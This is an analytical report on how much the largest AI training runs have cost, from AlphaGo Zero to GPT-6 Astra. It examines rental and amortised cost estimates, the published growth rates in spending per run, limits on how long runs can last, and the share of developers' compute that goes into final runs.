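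Training compute is the measure most favourable to AlphaStar. Carey uses a figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP a second for a full day), and AlphaStar's estimated compute is about a quarter higher. But AlphaStar's utilisation is a guess, so a lead that small means little. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* puts the increase in the largest runs at less than one doubling in the nearly three years after OpenAI drew attention to the rapid growth in training compute.

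AlphaStar was more likely than not the most expensive run of 2019. The main doubt is over OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2 that year, because its cost is harder to estimate. Google's chatbot Meena, published in January 2020, trained on 2,048 TPU cores for 30 days, which comes to only $1.5 million at $8 per device-hour. GPT-3 passed AlphaStar in May 2020, about seven months after the Nature paper, although the two cost roughly the same at rental prices if AlphaStar's total includes the ordinary processors. GPT-3 may not have set a record at rental prices, since its $4.6 million is about half of AlphaGo Zero's $8.8 million. The cost of the largest run seems to have changed little between 2017 and 2020, and it may have fallen.

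## Which training runs have cost the most since GPT-3?

After several flat years, the cost of the largest runs rose about a hundredfold between 2020 and 2025. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train at rental prices. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost an estimated $490 million. It took about 1,600 times as much training compute as GPT-3, but by then a dollar bought about 15 times as much computation.

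The table compares runs by their cost at rental prices, because this can be found or calculated for nearly every run. It also lists the amortised cost, with a dash if no figure is available.

| Model and developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Rental-price cost | Amortised cost | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $4.6 million | About $1.7 million | Developer's figures for size and data; outside estimate of cost |
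| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | $6.4 million | – | Developers' figures for size and data; outside estimate of cost |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | $12.4 million | About $3 million | Developer's chip-hours; outside estimate of cost |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | $78 million | $40 million | Outside estimate; chief executive's remark of "more than" $100 million |
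| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | About 5 × 10^25 | $191 million | $30 million | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | About $62 million | About $50 million | Developer's chip-hours, priced at $2 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Above 10^26 | Between about $140 million and $490 million | – | Outside estimate of compute |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Probably 2–3 × 10^26 | About $390 million | – | Outside estimate, partly from satellite images |
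| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | $490 million | Outside estimate from vague company statements |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | – | Perhaps $0.65–2.2 billion | – | Developer's statement on the number of chips; length of run assumed |

### From GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra

Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but was trained on slightly fewer tokens (270 billion). Stanford HAI estimates that the training run cost $6.4 million, only 40% more than the figure for GPT-3, although it took 2.7 times as much compute. The developers used Nvidia's A100 chip, which is newer than the V100 used for GPT-3.

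PaLM came six months later and is hardly any bigger, at 540 billion parameters. Google spent the extra money training it on 780 billion tokens of text, nearly three times as many. It reported using 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 for another 336, a total of 8.4 million chip-hours. The formula from Cottier and colleagues puts the cost of a new TPU v4 at about 38 cents an hour, which gives PaLM an amortised cost of roughly $3 million.

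PaLM cost $12.4 million and was the first of these language models to cost more than AlphaGo Zero, at $8.8 million. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because AlphaGo Zero's uses Google's full on-demand price and PaLM's uses a three-year rate. With a 55% long-term discount, AlphaGo Zero would have cost about $4 million, and GPT-3 would have passed it in 2020.

GPT-4 took about eight times PaLM's compute and cost about six times as much at rental prices. Most of the increase came from using more chips. Leaked accounts, which OpenAI has not confirmed, describe about 25,000 A100s running for around three months. Google then trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs in several data centres, using more than twice GPT-4's compute. Gemini Ultra was the most expensive run of 2023 at rental prices but not on amortised cost, for the reasons already given.

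### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's largest Llama model is the best check on the other figures because Meta published so much about it, though its cost at rental prices was not a record. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as PaLM. By the rule of six, that is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, with up to 16,384 running at once. The FLOP and chip-hour figures imply a utilisation of 35%, which is ordinary for a run of this size.

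At $2 per chip-hour, the Llama 3 run cost $62 million. Cottier and colleagues' formula gives about $48 million, including energy, if each H100 cost $30,000 before its share of the server and network and was a little over a year old when training began. Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*, a news article on Epoch AI's estimates, reports that Grok 4 cost nine times as much as Llama 3, which would put Llama 3 at about $54 million.

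The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's index puts the cost much higher, at $170 million. That works out to $5.50 for each of Meta's chip-hours, far more than a large customer paid for H100s at the time, so $50–60 million is the better estimate. Meta got nearly twice GPT-4's training compute for somewhat less than GPT-4's rental price. An H100 does about three times as many FLOP a second as an A100, and Meta took most of the benefit of the newer chips as savings.

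### GPT-4.5 and Grok 3

OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-4.5: it used far more of the new chips and ran them for longer. It has published neither the number of chips nor the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated both, using satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and another analyst's estimate of the cluster. Its ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

| Input | Low | High |
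|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The geometric means of the ranges are 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour. That comes to 185 million chip-hours and about $390 million. On these estimates, GPT-4.5 used six times as many chip-hours as Llama 3.1, with nearly four times as many chips running for about 50% longer.

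If the three uncertain inputs vary independently, there is an 80% chance the run cost between $200 million and $750 million, and about a 3% chance it cost more than $1 billion. A later article, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), puts the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million and that of GPT-4.5 slightly lower. It also uses "around $200 million" for GPT-4.5's pretraining in a worked example, but that figure is better read as a round number than as a second estimate.

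Some evidence from inside OpenAI also suggests that the run was unusually large. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI had to spread the training over several. It also lists prices 10 to 15 times those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's cheaper 2024 model. Those prices would fit a model that is expensive to run because it is big.

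xAI usually gets the credit for the first run above 10^26 FLOP. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok 3 is the first model in the dataset above that line. But 185 million H100-hours at 30 to 40% utilisation is 2.0 to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. xAI only switched on Colossus, its cluster in Memphis, that summer. So GPT-4.5 probably passed 10^26 first, and it looks later only because OpenAI did not release it until February 2025, the month in which Grok 3 also came out.

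Grok 3's cost is less certain, falling between roughly $140 million and $490 million. The lower figure is the cost of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The upper figure is the cost of Grok 4, since xAI scaled up its training between the two models. Either Grok 3 or GPT-4.5 could have been the more expensive run.

### Grok 4

xAI put much of the extra computation for Grok 4 into reinforcement learning. It used as much compute for that stage as for pretraining, which TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) calls a first for the industry. Reinforcement learning accounts for half of the $490 million cost if "as much" refers to chip time, and more than half if it refers to FLOP, because utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

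Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run in two ways, both based on 246 million H100-hours, which it derived from xAI's disclosures about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI then scaled up. Renting H100s at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gives $490 million. The amortised estimate, which adds the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, also gives $490 million. For earlier models, the rental estimate was typically about double the amortised one. The gap closed because the rent of an H100 had fallen to about $2 an hour, not much more than a large owner pays to buy and power one.

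Both methods use the figure of 246 million H100-hours, so their agreement is not evidence that it is right. It may be too low. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would require 57% utilisation over 246 million H100-hours. That would be high even for a run with no reinforcement learning. At 35% utilisation, the same compute would take about 400 million H100-hours and cost around $800 million.

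Less precise arithmetic could explain the mismatch without raising the cost. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so if xAI used them throughout, the required utilisation would drop to 29%. Alternatively, the FLOP figure may be too high. Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty in both numbers because xAI's statements are often vague. The $490 million is still the best available estimate, but it may not be accurate even to the nearest $100 million.

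### Why GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, that much compute would cost about $1 billion.

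OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind "reasoning models", which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared around September of that year. With these methods, tripling the small post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the huge pretraining budget. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its worked example, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old kind. The estimate is rough because the data are limited and the figure varies by benchmark.

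OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, which might well have produced a better model. But post-training a model of that size requires slow, expensive experiments and many suitable problems, and OpenAI was in a hurry. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster". Scaling up a smaller model was quicker and gave OpenAI a product that was cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much the lower running cost affected the decision.

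The evidence that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 is indirect, since OpenAI has published no total for either model. The comparison also depends on what counts as part of the run. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5, some of that model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total. The reduction also applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, probably used more compute than GPT-4.5's.

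Other leading models fit the same pattern as GPT-5. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Some models above that level, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat them. So in those years the most expensive model was often not the best one, and a list of record runs leaves out many of the models people used.

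### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI returned to very large training runs in 2026. It trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's GB200 systems at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI said this was its largest training run ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

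The chip count is well supported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the chips were used for pretraining, according to 吕's 2026 report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* refers in one place to 100,000 server racks, but each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, which would bring the total to about 7 million, and that is not believable for one run.

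Brockman's statement also implies that GPT-4.5 used no more than 100,000 chips, the top of Epoch AI's range. Astra had about 1.6 times as many chips as the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, and each was about 2.5 times as fast, at roughly 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP a second. Faster chips therefore contributed more to the increase than additional chips did. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of the newer chips would match Grok 4's training compute in 58 days.

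OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted, so outsiders can only estimate what a run of ordinary length would have cost. The table uses Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, 90 to 165 days, and two prices. The higher price is Sarı's median rent for the latest chips in November 2026. The lower one allows for the discount that a customer as large as OpenAI can expect, and for the rise in rents during the year.

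| Price per chip-hour | Cost per day | 90-day run | 165-day run | Days to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.45 | $13.1 million | $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion | 76 |
| $3.00 | $7.2 million | $0.65 billion | $1.2 billion | 139 |

Astra probably cost more than Grok 4. Every figure in the table is above the $490 million estimate for Grok 4. Even at the lower price, Astra's run would have had to finish within 68 days to cost less. These figures cover only pretraining, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also mentions "big bets" on reinforcement learning, which would add to the cost.

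### Has a single run cost $1 billion?

Measured by the price of the hardware, Astra and GPT-4.5 are by a wide margin the most expensive of the four runs compared here. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's hardware at $800 million. With their allowances for servers and networking, an H100 bought for $30,000 costs about $60,000 installed, so the 16,384 chips used for Llama 3.1 cost about $1 billion. GPT-4.5's cluster cost between $2.4 billion and $6 billion. Nvidia's newer chips are not cheaper than its older ones, so Astra's cluster must have cost at least $6 billion.

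Developing Grok 4 probably cost more than $1 billion. Cottier and colleagues estimate a model's whole development cost by multiplying the cost of its training run. Their middle multiplier, 2.2, gives $1.1 billion for Grok 4, excluding staff pay, and their full range gives $590 million to $2 billion. These multipliers come from much older models, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the hardware prices.

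Most people take training cost to mean the cost of the final run, and no final run is confirmed to have cost close to $1 billion. Cottier and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. GPT-4.5 is the best public candidate for such a run, but its estimated cost is less than half that. Amodei may have had a broader measure of cost in mind, or a run that outsiders don't know about.

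By the summer of 2026, Epoch AI's data did not contain a billion-dollar run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record for the most expensive run in that data, by amortised cost, up to July 2026. The record had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to about $400 million in 2023 dollars. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though Astra was released that month and the list may not have been updated.

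Astra is the named run most likely to have cost more than $1 billion, and the numbers above put the odds at about even. Other leading models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and Google's Gemini 4, could have cost as much or more. Developers could certainly afford runs of this size, since Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At least one developer very likely used $1 billion of computing, valued at rental prices, on a single final run by December 2026. This is an inference from the size of the clusters and budgets, because nobody has published the chip-hours that would prove it.

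### Less disclosure and unreleased models

Readers could calculate GPT-3's training compute from two numbers in OpenAI's 2020 paper. PaLM's developers also published the chip-hours. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety in its technical report. Meta kept publishing full figures for a time, which is consistent with the competition explanation, since it was giving its model away and had less to hide from competitors.

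Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was "not talking about the internal details" of Astra, then volunteered the number of GPUs. A company gains from showing that it can run an enormous cluster. The length of the run and the size of the model would be more useful to competitors, since together with the chip count they would reveal much of how the model was trained. For some models, outsiders can estimate compute only from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI did in its low-precision estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

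A list of the most expensive runs can include only models that have been announced. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that the largest models at any given time were probably public, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a good commercial reason to release it. But the release can come months after training ends. GPT-4 finished training seven months before its release and GPT-4.5 about five, so for much of 2022 and 2024 outsiders could not have listed the most expensive finished run. A company can also decide that a model is not worth releasing. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still in training, and then delayed it. If Meta had waited until the model was ready to announce it, outsiders might not have known about the run.

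This delay matters more now because clusters are growing so fast. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At $2 per H100-hour, a run that used all of it would cost $1 billion in two weeks, although its owner also needs computing for experiments and for serving users. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. At $3 per GPU-hour, a run on all of them would pass $1 billion on its 35th day.

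## How fast has spending per run grown?

The cost of the largest training runs has grown roughly 2.5- to 3-fold a year since 2020, doubling about every eight or nine months. Published estimates range from 1.6-fold to 3.5-fold a year. Over five years, growth of 2.4-fold a year multiplies the cost by 80, while 3.5-fold a year multiplies it by 525. Epoch AI produced or co-wrote all of these estimates, which differ mostly because the studies count different runs and start at different dates.

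To find a growth rate, researchers plot the logarithm of each run's cost against its release date and fit a straight line. They usually give the slope in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, which converts as follows:

yearly multiple = 10^slope

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log (yearly multiple)

A slope of 0.49 means 3.1-fold growth a year and a doubling every 7.4 months. An error that changes every run's cost by the same factor leaves the slope unchanged, so growth rates are more reliable than the dollar figures. When Cottier and colleagues varied their depreciation rate, for instance, the cost estimates changed but the growth rate hardly did.

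### The published rates

The first widely quoted growth rate was for computation rather than spending. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and found a 300,000-fold increase, or a doubling every 3.4 months. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the arithmetic operations directly. Otherwise it estimated them from chip time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. The two methods agree to within 10% for AlexNet, which trained on two GPUs for five or six days.

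OpenAI attributed the growth in computation mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. If computation per dollar improved at its long-run rate of about 1.3-fold a year, spending per run must have grown almost ninefold a year. Spending started very low, since most of the 2012–2014 results used between one and eight GPUs. OpenAI believed the hardware behind the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars. That is probably too low for AlphaGo Zero, since Hassabis reportedly put the cost of its hardware at $25–35 million.

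Epoch AI's 2023 study, which listed Minerva as the most expensive system, found that dollar costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year across 124 systems released between 2009 and 2022. This figure combines an estimate of 0.51 based on average GPU prices with one of 0.44 based on the actual chips used for 48 of the systems. Costs grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for 25 "large-scale" systems released since late 2015, which had used unusually large amounts of compute for their time.

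Cottier and colleagues counted only frontier models, which they defined as those in the top ten by training compute when released. They found 41 between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and amortised costs grew 2.4-fold a year. The first version of the study covered 45 models and gave the same rate (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, 2024).

The newest estimate is also the highest. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5-fold a year, but it gave no uncertainty range and did not explain its method.

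| Source | What grew | Sample | Yearly multiple (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Training compute | Well-known large runs, 2012–2017 | 11.5 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Hardware cost | 124 systems of all sizes, 2009–2022 | 3.1 (2.3–3.6) | 7.4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Hardware cost | 25 large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 1.6 (1.3–2.5) | 18 months |
| Cottier and colleagues | Amortised cost | 41 frontier models, 2015–2023 | 2.4 (2.0–2.9) | 9.5 months |
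| Cottier and colleagues | Amortised cost, without TPUs | 22 frontier models | 3.0 (2.4–3.7) | 7.6 months |
| Cottier and colleagues | Rental-price cost | 36 frontier models | 2.5 (2.1–3.1) | 9.1 months |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Training cost | Not stated | 3.5 | 6.6 months |

Doubling times and yearly multiples are easy to mix up. In September 2025, the headline on Epoch AI's database page gave a doubling time of eight months, but the text below it gave growth of 2.4 times a year, which is a doubling every nine and a half months.

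### Why the rates differ

The 1.6-fold rate for large-scale systems could not have lasted long alongside the faster rate for all systems, as Epoch AI recognised at the time. In mid-2022, the trend lines put the cost of training at about $1 million for a large-scale system and $80,000 for an average one. At the rates in the table, the average system would have cost as much as the large-scale ones within about four years.

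The rate was so low largely because of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's estimated cost was about 5,000 times the trend for its date, compared with about 50 times for PaLM. AlphaGo Zero came at the end of the data in OpenAI's analysis, which made growth look too fast in 2018, and near the start of the large-scale sample, which made growth look too slow in 2023.

The start date affects the estimated growth rate even with a much larger sample. For systems of all sizes, Epoch AI found growth of 2.8-fold a year from September 2015 but 3.8-fold from late October 2017, just after AlphaGo Zero appeared. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference could be partly chance.

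Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs raises Cottier and colleagues' estimate of the growth rate from 2.4-fold to 3.0-fold a year, and the line fits the data much better. The increase is more likely to come from dropping DeepMind's early game-playing systems, which are among the excluded models, than from the low prices assumed for TPUs. Those prices probably explain little of the difference, because switching to rental prices, which don't depend on the assumptions, raises the rate only to 2.5-fold.

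The number of models counted as frontier matters less. Cottier and colleagues found similar growth rates using the top three, five or twenty models instead of the top ten.

Growth estimates also differ because newer ones cover language models rather than AI systems in general. Epoch AI's 2024 study of training compute found that compute for the ten largest language models grew about tenfold a year between 2017 and 2024, if a single line is fitted. A line with a bend fits better, with growth slowing to fivefold a year around mid-2020. Language models had started small and caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds at about the time of GPT-3. The current fivefold rate for compute covers language models since 2020, so it may include the end of this catch-up. If the 3.5-fold rate for cost uses the same models, it would have the same bias and would leave out the AlphaGo systems.

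### The pause after AlphaGo Zero

By early 2021, OpenAI's trend had clearly broken. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* reports that the compute of the largest runs had less than doubled since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend line would have required a run with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion, and no known run came close to that.

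The shortfall is even larger when measured from AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every 3.4 months from that starting point, training compute would have reached 8 × 10^26 FLOP by April 2021, about 5,000 times what AlphaGo Zero used. That is more than the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released four years later.

The post was right that OpenAI's trend had ended, but the record for the largest run is a poor guide to what other developers were doing. AlphaGo Zero used so much more compute than other systems of its time that the rest of the field could grow quickly for years without passing it. When Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the compute of frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018, slower than the average of 6.9-fold a year between 2010 and mid-2020. With the two systems included, growth after 2018 was 3.3-fold a year.

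Epoch AI suggests that developers before 2018 used far less computation than they could have, so they could scale up quickly on small clusters. Going much beyond 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to arrange. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the date of the slowdown is uncertain by more than a year in either direction.

The record for training compute started rising again with GPT-3 and then climbed steadily. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 would put the largest run at 1–3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and GPT-4 is estimated at 2 × 10^25. The same growth would give 4–8 × 10^25 by December 2023, and Gemini Ultra is estimated at 5 × 10^25. By July 2025 the range would be 4 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27, and Grok 4 is near the bottom of it at about 5 × 10^26. Compute has grown quickly since 2020, but at less than half the yearly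 multiple that OpenAI found.

### More chips, longer runs and better prices

Compute has grown fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold, which implies that spending has grown about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5.

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold for the growth in compute, so spending could have grown 2.7- to 4.0-fold even if the chip figure is exactly right. That range overlaps with the 2.0–2.9 interval from Cottier and colleagues, so the two growth rates may be closer than the estimates of 2.4 and 3.5.

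Chip performance per dollar has also improved unevenly. It was almost flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to account for most new spending. While it was flat, developers needed bigger budgets for nearly all their extra compute. Since then, the same growth in compute has required a smaller increase in spending.

Spending growth can also be estimated from chip-hours. In Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth since 2018, more chips and longer runs raised chip-hours about 2.6-fold a year. The price of a chip-hour has changed much less, from $1.50 for a V100 in 2020 to about $2 for an H100 in 2025. This implies that spending has grown slightly faster than 2.6-fold a year. The true figure could be a little higher, because the growth rates of the separate factors multiply to less than the measured growth in compute. Some models probably lack data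 on one or more of the factors, which would explain the gap.

### Can runs keep getting longer?

The duration of frontier language-model training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models. If the cost of a run is growing 3.5-fold a year, the value of the hardware in use must therefore be growing about 2.5-fold a year.

There is an economic limit to how long a run should last. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer with a fixed release date can sometimes train a better model by starting later. Suppose the run starts at time S and must end at time T, and that efficiency improves at a continuous rate g. The useful training it achieves is proportional to:

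(T − S) × e^(gS)

The bracket is the time available, and the exponential is the efficiency at the start, which in this model stays fixed during the run. The product is greatest when the run lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI estimates that hardware improvements raise computation per dollar 1.35-fold a year, which alone gives g = 0.30 and a best length of more than three years. It also estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these give g = 1.40 and a best length of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

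Delaying a run by one month improves its efficiency by about 12%. The delay is worthwhile for a developer planning a 12-month run, who would lose only 8% of the training time, but not for one planning a three-month run, who would lose a third. On current trends, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, though the interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

Developers do not seem to plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a study from a 2023 mentoring programme, tested an earlier version of the model on 95 runs. On average, the runs used GPUs 2.5 years out of date, which roughly halved the computation they got per dollar. New chips arrive every year or two, so waiting a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. A developer can also keep using its chips after the run ends. Members of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, said they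 did not time their runs around hardware improvements because these were too hard to predict.

The nine-month limit can still be about right even if developers don't decide run length this way. The longest run in the study's data lasted six months. A researcher at Epoch AI later commented that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected runs of more than about a year to be rare while chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. Competition gives developers another reason to keep runs short, so nine months is more useful as a ceiling than as a prediction.

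Once runs stop getting longer, further growth in compute will have to come from more or better chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Combined with 1.4-fold annual growth in run length, that gives 4.6-fold annual growth in compute per run, close to the growth in training compute. To keep up fivefold growth without longer runs, a developer would need to build clusters faster or spread a run over several sites.

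### Testing the rates on individual runs

Training cost at rental prices rose 107-fold in the 5.1 years from GPT-3 ($4.6 million) to Grok 4 ($490 million), an average of 2.5-fold a year. The table shows the same calculation from four starting points, all ending with Grok 4.

| Starting run | Years to Grok 4 | Yearly growth at rental prices | Yearly growth in amortised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 7.7 | 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
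| AlphaStar (October 2019) | 5.7 | 2.4-fold | 3.4-fold |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 5.1 | 2.5-fold | 3.0-fold |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.3 | 2.2-fold | 2.9-fold |

Starting with AlphaGo Zero gives a much lower rate because the period includes the pause. At rental prices, the other three starting points give rates between 2.2- and 2.5-fold a year.

Amortised cost grew faster than rental price from every starting point, partly because the two measures have converged. AlphaStar's rental price was about seven times its amortised cost, while Grok 4's two estimates are the same. The 3.4-fold rate for AlphaStar is the least certain figure in the table, because it depends on a guess at what Google paid for its TPUs. AlphaStar's full cost range gives rates from 2.5-fold to 4.5-fold.

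None of the rental figures supports growth of 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, spending per run would have risen from GPT-3's cost in 2020 to $2.8 billion by the time of Grok 4, nearly six times Grok 4's estimated cost. At 2.4-fold a year, it would have reached $410 million, which is much closer. The rough range for GPT-6 Astra, $0.65–2.2 billion in September 2026, implies growth of 2.2- to 2.7-fold a year since GPT-3. If Grok 4 actually cost $800 million, the growth rate from GPT-3 to Grok 4 would rise only from 2.5-fold to 2.7-fold a year.

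Both parts of the calculation contribute to the gap. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, and computation per dollar grew 1.7-fold instead of 1.49-fold. Dividing 4.2 by 1.7 gives the 2.5-fold annual growth in cost. The 1.7 may be too high, since the compute estimate for Grok 4 implies unusually high utilisation. The fivefold rate describes a group of leading language models, many of which were much smaller than GPT-3 in 2020, so the group's compute could grow faster than the record for a single run.

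A record also rises in jumps, so its growth rate depends on the date of measurement. Poleg's chart shows a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4. That is 2.7-fold a year if measured up to Grok 4's release in July 2025, but only twofold a year if measured up to July 2026, when the data ended without a clear new record.

The best estimate is therefore that spending on the most expensive runs has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2020 at rental prices, and about 3-fold a year in amortised cost. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold may be right for leading language models as a group, but it is too high for the most expensive runs. Developers' total spending on computing has probably grown at least as fast. Epoch AI estimates that it is now growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

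## How much of a developer's spending goes into one run?

Final training runs take up a small part of what AI developers spend on computing. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, which is computation for research and training rather than for serving users. About $500 million of that went into the final runs of the models it released.

That estimate covered one company in one year. In March 2026 Denain and Wu added two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January, which required them to disclose their computing costs.

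| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $10.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $4.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $8.10 |

No company has published how the rest of the money divides between experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. News reports on OpenAI's 2024 finances separated "training" ($3 billion) from "research", but Epoch AI merged the two because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes them. Even with "research" excluded, final runs account for only 16% of the $3 billion.

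GPT-4.5's final training run cost roughly $390 million, about four-fifths of OpenAI's spending on final runs. The other models cost far less. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training compute between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the middle of that range would cost about $31 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute for the year was 160 times that amount.

These shares are much lower than the 45% implied by Cottier and colleagues' middle multiplier of 2.2. But that multiplier covers the work behind one model, while a company's R&D compute also covers research for later models and unsuccessful projects.

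### How solid are the three shares?

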